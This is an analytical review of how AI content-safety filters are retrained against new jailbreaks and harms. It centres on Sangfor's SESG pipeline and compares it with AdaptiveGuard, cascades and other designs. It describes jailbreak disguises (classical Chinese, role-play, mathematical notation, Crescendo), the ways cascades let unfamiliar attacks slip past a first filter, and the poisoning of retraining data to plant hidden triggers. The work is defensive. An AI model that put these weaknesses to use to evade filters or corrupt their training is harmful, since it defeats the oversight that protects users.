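Most of the surviving examples are useful for training the filter, but many cover cases it already handles well. To identify these, the validation agent runs the current filter on every example eight times with some randomness. The agent labels an example hard if the filter gets it wrong at least once or if the filter's average confidence is 0.8 or lower. An example that the filter classifies correctly all eight times, with an average confidence of 0.95, is easy.

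The agent keeps every hard example and a limited number of easy ones:

easy examples kept = rate × number of hard examples with the same label

The rate is 0.5 for the label the filter handles better and 0.25 for the other. In the gambling round, the filter mostly erred by letting harmful requests through, so the lower rate applied to harmful examples. The training set sizes that Ming and colleagues report imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The agent would then have kept about 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740 hard and easy examples out of 4,000.

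The easy examples correct a bias that the hard ones introduce. If nearly three quarters of a batch is harmful, the filter can reduce its errors by blocking more of everything. Adding extra harmless examples counters this and rehearses what the filter already does well. Ming and colleagues tested the idea on two threats where the filter had opposite faults:

| Training examples | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless blocked | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless blocked |
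|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current filter, before the round | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard, with more easy ones on the weaker side | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard, with more easy ones on the stronger side | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training on hard examples alone clearly hurt performance. Ming and colleagues report a loss of eight to nine F1 points on both threats, but their F1 of 89.4 for role-play doesn't match their recall and false positive rates, which imply about 93.6, a loss of roughly five points. Piet and colleagues found the same problem when they retrained their detector each week on only the half of the data on which its predictions were least certain. It caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when retrained on all the data and 98.0% when never retrained.

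The benefit over using all 4,000 examples is smaller. On gambling, the filter made about 10 mistakes in 756 test cases when trained on Sangfor's selection and about 19 when trained on the full batch. On role-play, it did equally well with either. Ming and colleagues stress that smaller batches save training time in every later round, but the saving looks slight. The first version was trained on about 200,000 records, and each later round probably has to include them to preserve the filter's general skills. If so, dropping 1,200 to 2,000 new examples shortens training by 1% at most.

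### Why Sangfor starts again from the base model

Each round starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B base model and trains all its weights on the examples kept from every round so far. Continuing from the filter already in use would risk catastrophic forgetting. Starting over also makes a bad round easy to undo, because staff go back to the previous version and nothing from the failed attempt carries into the next one. If they later found that a batch was faulty, they could delete it and retrain without it, whereas a filter built through a series of small updates would still be affected by it.

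Full retraining worked poorly for Yang and colleagues, probably because they trained only on new attacks. Sangfor also trains on harmless counterparts to the attacks and on all earlier threats.

Because the model is small, training takes only about 6 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Ming and colleagues also repeated all six rounds with other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and every version finished with scores above 95 on all six threats. The largest did only slightly better than Sangfor's own model on most threats, which is a good reason to keep the smaller one.

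The training set will keep growing. Sangfor encountered 15 new threats in two months. At that rate, the set would gain around 200,000 examples a year, doubling its original size, so training might take 12 hours instead of 6 by the end of the first year. Piet and colleagues raise the same concern about their own detector, which also retrains on everything it has collected.

Sangfor may not need to retrain every weight. Piet and colleagues trained only a small output layer on top of a frozen model. Trained on human labels, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks, about the same as full retraining. Trained on its own labels, it caught 95.6%, slightly less than the 96.4% caught without retraining. Updating a small part may therefore be enough when the labels are good, and Sangfor puts a lot of effort into its labels.

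### Release, repair or start again

After training, the routing agent tests the new filter on the new threat and on all the earlier ones. Its decision depends on the F1 scores:

- It releases the filter if the score on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points.
- It sends the round back to the generation agent if the score on the new threat is below 90.
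- It repairs the filter in all other cases, including when the new threat scores well but an old one has dropped too far.

The repair stage uses reinforcement learning. The filter judges each example eight times and receives a reward for correct labels. Missing a harmful request carries a larger penalty than a false alarm, and examples that the filter often gets wrong get more weight. If a repaired filter still falls short, the round goes back to the generation agent. After two failures on the same threat, the system refers it to a person.

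Two of the six rounds needed repair. Repair raised the score from 92.65 to 96.65 in the classical Chinese round and from 93.46 to 98.44 in the role-play round, where it also improved the filter's score on every threat it had learned earlier. However, the score on mathematical disguises, which the filter had not yet been trained on, was 68.7 with the repair and 73.2 without it. This single comparison could be chance, but further training on known threats may make a filter slightly worse at unknown ones.

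The rule about old threats compares each version only with the one just before it, so a filter could lose 4 points on the same threat in every round and still pass. That didn't happen in these six rounds. After the last one, every threat scored no more than half a point below its score after its own round, except role-play, which was 0.6 points lower.

A filter can also score an F1 of 95 while wrongly blocking many harmless cases. The test set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful cases and 56 harmless ones. A filter that caught every harmful case but wrongly blocked 13 of the harmless ones, or 23%, would score 95.2 and qualify for release. Sangfor's filter made only two mistakes on the whole set. A separate limit on false positives would make the release rule safer, especially for small test sets.

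### How long a round takes

The staff's part takes about 2 hours. The generation agent then takes about 5 hours, validation 3 and training 6, for a total of 16. A repair adds about 8 more, bringing the total to 24. When Sangfor's staff did the work by hand, they labelled a batch, trained the filter, looked at its failures and usually repeated the cycle several times, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. SESG therefore takes about a fifth to three fifths of the time and a small fraction of the human work.

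Training takes 6 of the 16 hours, a much larger share than in Anthropic's rapid response, because Sangfor has automated most of the steps around it. Generating and checking the examples still takes longer than training on them.

A full update takes longer than the 16 to 24 hours, because enough examples of the threat have to arrive and staff have to notice them before a round starts. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass release review, so there is also a wait at the end. Even so, Sangfor has clearly sped up. Its staff used to handle at most three or four threats a month, whereas SESG closed 14 of 15 threats in the two months from April.

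### What six rounds achieved

The scores below are F1. The AdaptiveGuard column comes from Ming and colleagues' own test of that system on the same threats.

| Threat, in order of arrival | New in | First version | After its own round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | form | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.59 |
| False claims about territory | content | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 18.80 |
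| Dangerous safety advice | content | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 70.05 |
| Gambling | content | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 86.35 |
| Role-play | form | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 94.49 |
| Mathematical notation | form | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

Each round fixed the threat that prompted it without undoing earlier fixes, but training on one threat did little to help with others. Over the first five rounds, the score on mathematical disguises rose only from 58 to 69, and training on false territorial claims didn't help at all with dangerous safety advice. Sangfor will probably need a new round for every new threat, which makes the speed of each round matter more.

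The filter's general performance stayed roughly steady through the updates. Its scores rose by 0.1 to 3 points on five of six public benchmarks and fell by 0.2 on the other, the moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022. Its score on that set dropped 4 points after the gambling round and later recovered. Some larger fixed filters score higher on these benchmarks.

The improvements on new threats are less certain, because Sangfor built the test sets mostly from its filter's mistakes on its own traffic. They contain harmful requests that the filter had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly blocked, plus some harmless cases that staff wrote. Such a set makes the filter look worse than a random sample would, so the scores in the "first version" column are probably too low. Sangfor kept the 30 or more examples that seed a round out of the test set, which removes exact copies, but the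 same group of users may have sent both the seed and test examples. *Persona Guardrail* guards against this by keeping all variants from one attack campaign together.

Ming and colleagues therefore also tested the filter on three published attacks that they had not trained on. It scored 94.0 on a classical Chinese attack, 97.1 on a role-play attack and 92.4 on one that uses symbolic logic. These scores make the filter look better than it was, because the three sets contain no harmless requests. The filter can't raise a false alarm on them, so F1 depends on recall alone:

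F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

Solving for recall gives about 89%, 94% and 86%. The filter still missed about 14% of the symbolic attacks, down from about 44% for the first version. This large improvement shows that the filter learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's customers. But its recall on symbolic attacks is well below what its score of 97 on Sangfor's own mathematical examples suggests.

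### Why AdaptiveGuard missed two of the threats

AdaptiveGuard came close to Sangfor's filter on the three disguises and did better on the published role-play attack, scoring 98.9 to Sangfor's 97.1. AdaptiveGuard failed on false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, where its detector never started an update.

Both systems look for unfamiliar requests, but AdaptiveGuard measures distance from the centres of its training data. A question about hot pot falls well within the normal range of everyday questions, whatever it assumes about Chongqing. Sangfor's score depends only on the nearest training samples. A new kind of harm in plain words may be close to a centre but have no near neighbours, which is probably part of the reason SESG can find such threats. It also helps that staff look at requests in groups, because a false claim about a border is easier to notice when thirty of them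 appear together.

On the four threats where its detector did react, AdaptiveGuard flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues trained it on the whole batch that SESG had generated, so it would probably have scored lower on its own. On gambling, both systems had the same examples, but AdaptiveGuard reached 86 and Sangfor's filter reached 98. The small adapter seems to have learned less from them than full retraining did, though the filters may have differed in other ways. AdaptiveGuard's update was sometimes faster than Sangfor's.

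AdaptiveGuard failed to notice false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice in the test, so the test doesn't show how well it would have learned them. A company could use SESG's method to find threats, make a small, quick update, and do the full retraining afterwards.

### Where the system still needs people

SESG failed to handle only one threat, an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training AI models. The models that write SESG's training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor and the round failed twice before Sangfor's staff took over. AdaptiveGuard avoids this problem because it trains on the attack prompts themselves and doesn't need a model to write examples.

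SESG also handles only single requests or single exchanges, which Sangfor says make up almost all of its customers' traffic. The system cannot yet learn from a gradual jailbreak such as Crescendo. Services whose users hold long conversations would have to solve this before adopting it.

Sangfor has chosen to keep having staff confirm every threat before a round begins. Uber's engineers made a similar choice, while *GuardrailAgent* has no human check. The case for checking is stronger when the examples will train a model. Anthropic and two British research institutes found that 250 malicious documents could plant a simple hidden behaviour in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, no matter how much other training data there was. The models were trained from scratch, so the number may not apply to a safety filter, but the result suggests that a large training set offers little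 protection by itself.

Sangfor puts the human check where it takes the least work, since a person can read 30 examples closely but not the 4,000 that the system generates from them. An attacker who slipped a few misleading requests into the 30 could influence a large part of the batch. However, the generation agent and the validation agent both rely on the boundary that staff write in those 2 hours to classify requests as harmful. If staff draw it in the wrong place, thousands of examples will repeat the error, and the validation agent will approve them.

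Staff also decide which subjects the filter should block. Sangfor's ten categories of harm follow the content rules where it operates, and they include subversion of state power and damage to the country's reputation. The system that trained the filter on gambling within a day can train it to block a political opinion just as quickly.

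## Comparing the designs: coverage, delay and cost

The table sets out what each design changes and what its developers have shown. The fifth column gives before-and-after figures where they exist.

| Design | What developers change | Update time | New threats covered | Effect on harmless requests | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned guard | Extra weights on a guard model | No figure; probably hours | New in form; weaker on variants | Slight rise in refusals | Benchmark with attacks prepared in advance |
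| Anthropic's rapid tier | A whole classifier | Often 1–10 days | New in form | Blocks on one biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5% | Company test on earlier attacks |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The architecture | Months | Split-up questions and coded answers | Refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050% of traffic | Paid testers and a shadow run |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber | A whole classifier | At most 18 days | One reported technique | More blocks on coding requests; no figure | Public incident |
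| Claude Fable 5, biology | Constitution, data and classifier | Several weeks | None; the aim was fewer blocks | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Company test |
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | The written policy | No figure | Mainly new in content | No figure | Tests of fixed policies |
| Persona Guardrail | A list of allowed requests | Minutes to edit; no figure with review | Mainly new in content | Wrong blocks went from 3.7% to 3.6% | Company benchmark and live use |
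| Class-RAG | A library of examples | Minutes to hours | Close to stored examples | No single figure | Public datasets |
| GuardrailAgent | A library that updates itself | As often as the operator chooses | Close to published attacks | 1.6% of harmless prompts blocked | Ten known attacks |
| AdaptiveGuard | A small adapter | 0.6 seconds per training step | New in form | F1 on ordinary prompts steady at about 85 | Small research tests |
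| RouteGuard | One specialist and the router | No figure | Mainly new in content | No separate figure | Research test adding threats in turn |
| Sangfor's SESG | All weights of a small model | 16–24 hours | Both kinds | Wrong blocks fell from 17.8% to 1.5% on gambling and from 66.9% to 1.7% on role-play | Live threats, company test sets |

The update times cover different stages, so they can't be compared fairly. AdaptiveGuard's 0.6 seconds covers a single training step, and Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours leaves out the wait for examples and the release review. The 18 days for Fable 5 run from the government's order to the announcement of a fix.

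### How long a gap stays open

If developers fix each bypass before the next one appears, then:

share of time open = (time to notice + build + test + release) / time between bypasses

Anthropic reported in 2025 that building and testing a classifier took just under 3 hours, and that release sometimes added days. If release takes 2 days, staff need 1 day to notice a bypass, and a new one appears every 20 days, then a bypass works for 1 + 0.125 + 2 = 3.125 days out of every 20. That is about 16% of the time, which is within Anthropic's estimate of one day in five to ten. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the fifth row.

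| Change to the example | Days open per bypass | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 15.6% |
| Building and testing take no time at all | 3.0 | 15.0% |
| Staff notice after 2 hours instead of 1 day | 2.2 | 11.0% |
| Release takes half a day instead of 2 days | 1.6 | 8.1% |
| Both quicker noticing and quicker release | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| Bypasses appear every 40 days instead of every 20 | 3.1 | 7.8% |

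Instant training would save Anthropic about half a percentage point. Halving the frequency of bypasses, which is the job of the slow-updating layer, would help about as much as shortening the release time from two days to half a day.

When fixes are slow, the simple formula overstates the share of time with at least one gap open, because gaps from bypasses that arrive at random sometimes overlap. Allowing for overlap, the share is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the time a gap stays open and T is the average time between bypasses. This gives 14.5% instead of 15.6% for the example, and 59% instead of 90% for a fix that takes 18 days.

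Neither version protects against an attacker who can wait. In the example, an attacker who arrives just after a fix has to wait only 17 days for the next bypass, provided they hear about it.

Training speed matters more at Sangfor, which met 15 threats in two months, about one every four days. A 16-hour round would leave some gap open about 17% of the time, even if staff noticed every threat immediately and release took no time. Cutting training from 6 hours to 1 would reduce that to about 11%. Each of Sangfor's gaps is narrower than a universal jailbreak, though, since a filter that misses gambling requests can still block everything else.

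Companies have several ways to notice new attacks and harms sooner. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Sangfor's security staff gather new techniques from customers' reports, their own attack exercises, recent papers and security forums, according to Ming and colleagues. To catch harms that nobody has reported, Sangfor's system flags a request as unfamiliar if its novelty score is higher than 99% of those in the training data. The system recalculates this cutoff after every update, so harms the filter has learned are no longer flagged as unfamiliar.

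Release is harder to shorten because it includes the checks that catch bad updates. DoorDash, a food delivery company, lets its teams run a new moderation setup on past data before release, and a person marks each result right or wrong. In the talk *SafeChat*, Pereira, a DoorDash engineer, says she trusts a test of about a thousand examples because reviewers given more start answering carelessly. But if a system makes no mistakes on a thousand harmless examples, that shows only that its error rate on such examples is probably below 0.3%. That limit is six times the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged. A service with a target that low needs a shadow run on live traffic, which is slow unless the service gets a lot of traffic.

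### When the first filter is out of date

A quick update to a classifier helps only if that classifier receives the attack. If an outdated first filter in a cascade forwards 10% of new attacks to the second filter, and developers update the second to 99% recall on the attacks it receives, the cascade catches 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9% of the new attacks.

Cascades lose much less recall on threats that the first filter covers. *CT0* (2026) describes a security model with an 8-millisecond classifier that refers uncertain requests to a slower judge. In a test on 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests, the judge alone caught 289 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones, while the cascade caught 279 and wrongly flagged 32. The cascade sent only 129 of the 510 requests to the judge, so it avoided about three quarters of the judge calls and lost about 3 percentage points of recall.

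Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a cascade on unfamiliar threats. The cascade starts with fixed text patterns, followed by a small classifier that scores a prompt mainly by its words and phrases. A Mamba language model with 130 million parameters judges only the prompts that the small classifier is unsure about. The researchers trained the small classifier on four collections of jailbreaks and tested the cascade on 3,196 harmful prompts from five other collections, plus 100 harmless prompts.

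Mamba on its own caught 97.5% of the harmful prompts, while the cascade caught only about 40%, calculated from the published scores. The classifier gives almost no weight to words it never met in training, so it confidently labels unfamiliar attacks harmless. Majhi and colleagues say that 72% of the attacks were passed this way and never reached Mamba. However, they also report that Mamba recovered 397 attacks from the same set, which would put the confident passes nearer 60%. At either figure, most of the attacks never reached Mamba, so updating it could not have helped catch them.

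The result makes Mamba look better than it is. A filter that blocked everything would have scored higher than Mamba did, because 97% of the prompts were harmful. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it wrongly blocked about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Some of the five collections, such as AdvBench, also consist of plainly worded harmful requests, which a classifier trained on jailbreak templates could easily miss.

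The table compares several ways developers can respond to the threat in the example. It uses the proportions of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, in which the second filter needs three times as much computing as the first and receives about 10% of traffic.

| Response | Share of the new threat caught | Computing per item |
|---|---|---|
| Update only the second filter | 9.9% | 1.3 |
| Also send it a random 5% of what the first filter cleared | 14.4% | 1.4 |
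| Run the updated second filter on everything, in parallel | At least 99% | 4.0 |
| Update the first filter too, so that it passes on 95% | 94.1% | 1.3 |

Checking a random sample of requests stops few attacks, but it is a good way to detect that an attack is happening. Suppose an attack that the first filter misses completely arrives 300 times in a day. If the service sends 1% of cleared requests to a second filter that would recognise the attack 99% of the time, the chance of at least one detection that day is 95%. Each sampled request that the second filter flags also gives developers a labelled example of the first filter's mistakes, which they need for its next update.

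Running the updated filter on everything gives the best immediate protection but triples the computing in this example. A developer could stop doing this once the first filter is ready. If the updated filter ran on everything for three days out of every 20, average computing would be about 1.7 units instead of 4, but the developer would still need enough spare capacity for those three days.

Adding a small filter in parallel reduces usefulness even less. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four filters on users' requests, singly and in combination. A filter with 20 billion parameters cut successful attacks by 70% and usefulness by 6.7%. Adding one with 86 million parameters raised the reduction in attacks to 82% and the loss of usefulness to only 7.0%. The pair would have cut attacks by 86% if their misses had been independent, so their misses overlapped somewhat more than chance would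 predict. All four filters together stopped 95% of the attacks but cut usefulness by 11.5%. A developer can therefore add one small filter for a new threat with little loss of usefulness, but the loss grows as more filters are added.

Updating the first filter is the best lasting fix, and it shouldn't delay the response much, because developers can train both filters on the same new data. They could also lower the first filter's threshold, but that helps only when the attacks score just below it. Majhi and colleagues sent Mamba either a narrow or a wide band of uncertain prompts. The layered system caught about 32% of the harmful prompts with the narrow band and about 40% with the wide one, both far less than Mamba caught alone.

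Another remedy is to have the first filter check for something that changes slowly, as OpenAI does by checking only whether a conversation concerns biology. Pereira describes DoorDash's first filter as clearing messages that are obviously safe and sending everything else to a large language model, which would send unfamiliar abuse onward by default. But in the pipeline she shows, a message goes on only if the small model gives it an unsafe score above 0.5, so the filter could still miss a new kind of abuse that the model hasn't learned to detect.

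### Do quick patches make a filter stricter?

Anthropic's experience suggests that fast updates reduce precision and that slower work then restores it. Its quick retraining test and its cyber patch of June 2026 both led to more blocks on harmless requests, and two later releases removed most of the extra cyber blocking. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a similar warning about a third set of Fable 5 safeguards, which restrict help with building frontier AI models. It said users might see more false positives while it refined those classifiers against new threats.

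Other updates caused little or no increase in wrong blocks. Sangfor's updates, which take a day, sharply reduced wrong blocks on the threats they addressed. Uber's revised list caught many more out-of-scope requests without blocking more legitimate ones. Peng and colleagues kept refusals nearly level by resetting the guard's threshold after training.

The difference between these cases probably comes from the harmless half of the training data. For a new disguise, Ming and colleagues require 20% to 30% of the harmless examples to be difficult cases that resemble the attack, and for a new kind of harm they require all of them to be. Anthropic suggested much the same remedy for its own classifier.

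Classifiers can also be strict by design, as with the wide safety margin Anthropic chose for Fable 5. The claim that slow retraining restores precision is based mostly on Anthropic's figures for narrowing that margin, which don't distinguish better classification from looser filtering.

Slow retraining is more clearly useful when a service collects many small patches. Ten stopgap rules that each wrongly block 0.01% of traffic can together wrongly block 0.1% of traffic, twice the share that Cunningham and colleagues' whole system flagged. Developers can add the examples behind each rule to the next full training run and then delete the rules.

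The harm from a strict patch also depends on what happens after a flag. DoorDash asks its language model for severity scores instead of a yes or no. The service masks a swear word, blocks an insult and, after a threat, offers the other person a free cancellation. A false positive on a mild word therefore only masks that word. Staff can also tighten or loosen the filter quickly, because they can move the thresholds or add a category without rebuilding the system.

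### Keeping attackers out of the training data

*Rapid Poison* showed that when a classifier is quickly retrained on new attacks, attackers can corrupt it through that training data.

The first safeguard is to have a person confirm the threat before training begins, as Sangfor requires. This matters because each original example can influence much of the training data. In Peng and colleagues' method, a single observed jailbreak shapes a thousand variants. In Sangfor's, if 30 examples contribute equally to a batch of 4,000, each shapes about 130 items, or 3%. In the earlier calculation, two hours of reading would raise the share of time a gap stays open by only 0.4 percentage points. A sample of the variants is also worth reading, in case a real jailbreak contained hidden instructions for the model that wrote them.

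Uber limits how many examples can come from any one source, which forces an attacker to control many accounts. Such limits do little if accounts are free, so a service should probably count examples by paying customer or verified organisation where it can.

Held-out tests catch broad damage but can miss a planted weakness. If an attacker has taught the filter to block any request that mentions a certain small company, and one harmless request in 10,000 mentions it, a test set of 1,000 harmless requests has only about a 10% chance of including one. A shadow run on a million requests would include about 100, and staff who compare the old and new filters' verdicts could notice the cluster of new blocks. A planted gap that lets attacks through is harder to find this way, because it shows up only when someone uses the trigger.

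If a bad batch does get through, developers can return to the previous version and retrain without it, as Sangfor can. Rollback works much better against wrong blocks, which users complain about, than against missed attacks, which nobody reports.

### One small model or two layers

Sangfor's results support using one small model and retraining it often. This design has no first filter that can become outdated, and staff have only one model to test, release and roll back. Retraining takes 6 hours on eight chips, so doing it daily would use the equivalent of two chips running around the clock, which most companies that run their own AI service can afford.

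One model can also cost little to run. Majhi and colleagues estimate that Mamba costs $6.80 per million requests when it checks everything, compared with $3.58 for their cascade on the unfamiliar attacks. At DoorDash's volume of 4 million chat messages a day, the cascade would save about $13 a day. But the cascade performed worse than Mamba on two of their three tests. On familiar attacks, its F1 was 91, while Mamba scored 96 and the small classifier alone scored nearly 97. Much of the loss came from the fixed text patterns at the front, which decided about 18% of the cases before either model ran. The cascade did slightly better than Mamba only on text garbled with misspellings and invisible characters.

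Layers save money when the final judge is a large model. DoorDash found that calls to a large language model took 2 to 10 seconds each, too slow for a chat between a customer and a driver. Its small classifier answers nine in ten requests within 100 milliseconds and passes fewer than 10% of messages to the large model. At GuardrailAgent's cost of $0.009 per request, sending all 4 million daily messages to a large model would cost $36,000 a day, and sending a tenth of them would cost $3,600. Safety incidents involving verbal abuse fell by about half after the launch, though other changes at the company may have contributed. DoorDash has trained the small classifier nine times, so the cost that Pereira calls one-time recurs with each update.

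A second argument for layers concerns the days before anyone notices a new threat. Ming and colleagues ran other companies' frozen filters on the same six threats, which allows a rough test. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 57, and the version with 8 billion averaged 66. For YuFeng-XGuard, another family of open filters, the averages were 58 and 73. Sangfor's model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 58 before its updates and 98 after them. Larger filters did better on most of the threats they hadn't trained on, but retraining helped far more once examples existed. The comparison is a little unfair to Sangfor's first version because its own mistakes made up much of the test.

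These figures suggest using a large, general filter for threats that nobody has noticed yet, and a small one that developers retrain as soon as they have examples. The two would have to run in parallel, because a small model in front would stop unfamiliar requests from reaching the large one. Running both takes more computing and adds false positives, but it lets each filter catch some of what the other misses. In Majhi and colleagues' test on familiar attacks, only 23% of the errors made by Mamba or one of their word-based classifiers were made by both.

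Two layers also limit the damage from a bad update. If a single model learns from poisoned data, the whole filter is compromised until staff notice, whereas a second filter trained on separate data may still block some of the attacks. But the second filter needs its own tests and updates, and a company with a small safety team may maintain one model better than two.

No published study appears to compare these two arrangements at equal cost, including staff time and the computing needed for running and retraining. Majhi and colleagues come closest, but they left out training. Cunningham and colleagues compared the running costs of several layered systems but did not measure how quickly each could learn a new attack. Ming and colleagues measured updates in detail, but they compared their retrained filter only with frozen filters and AdaptiveGuard, not with a layered system on the same budget.
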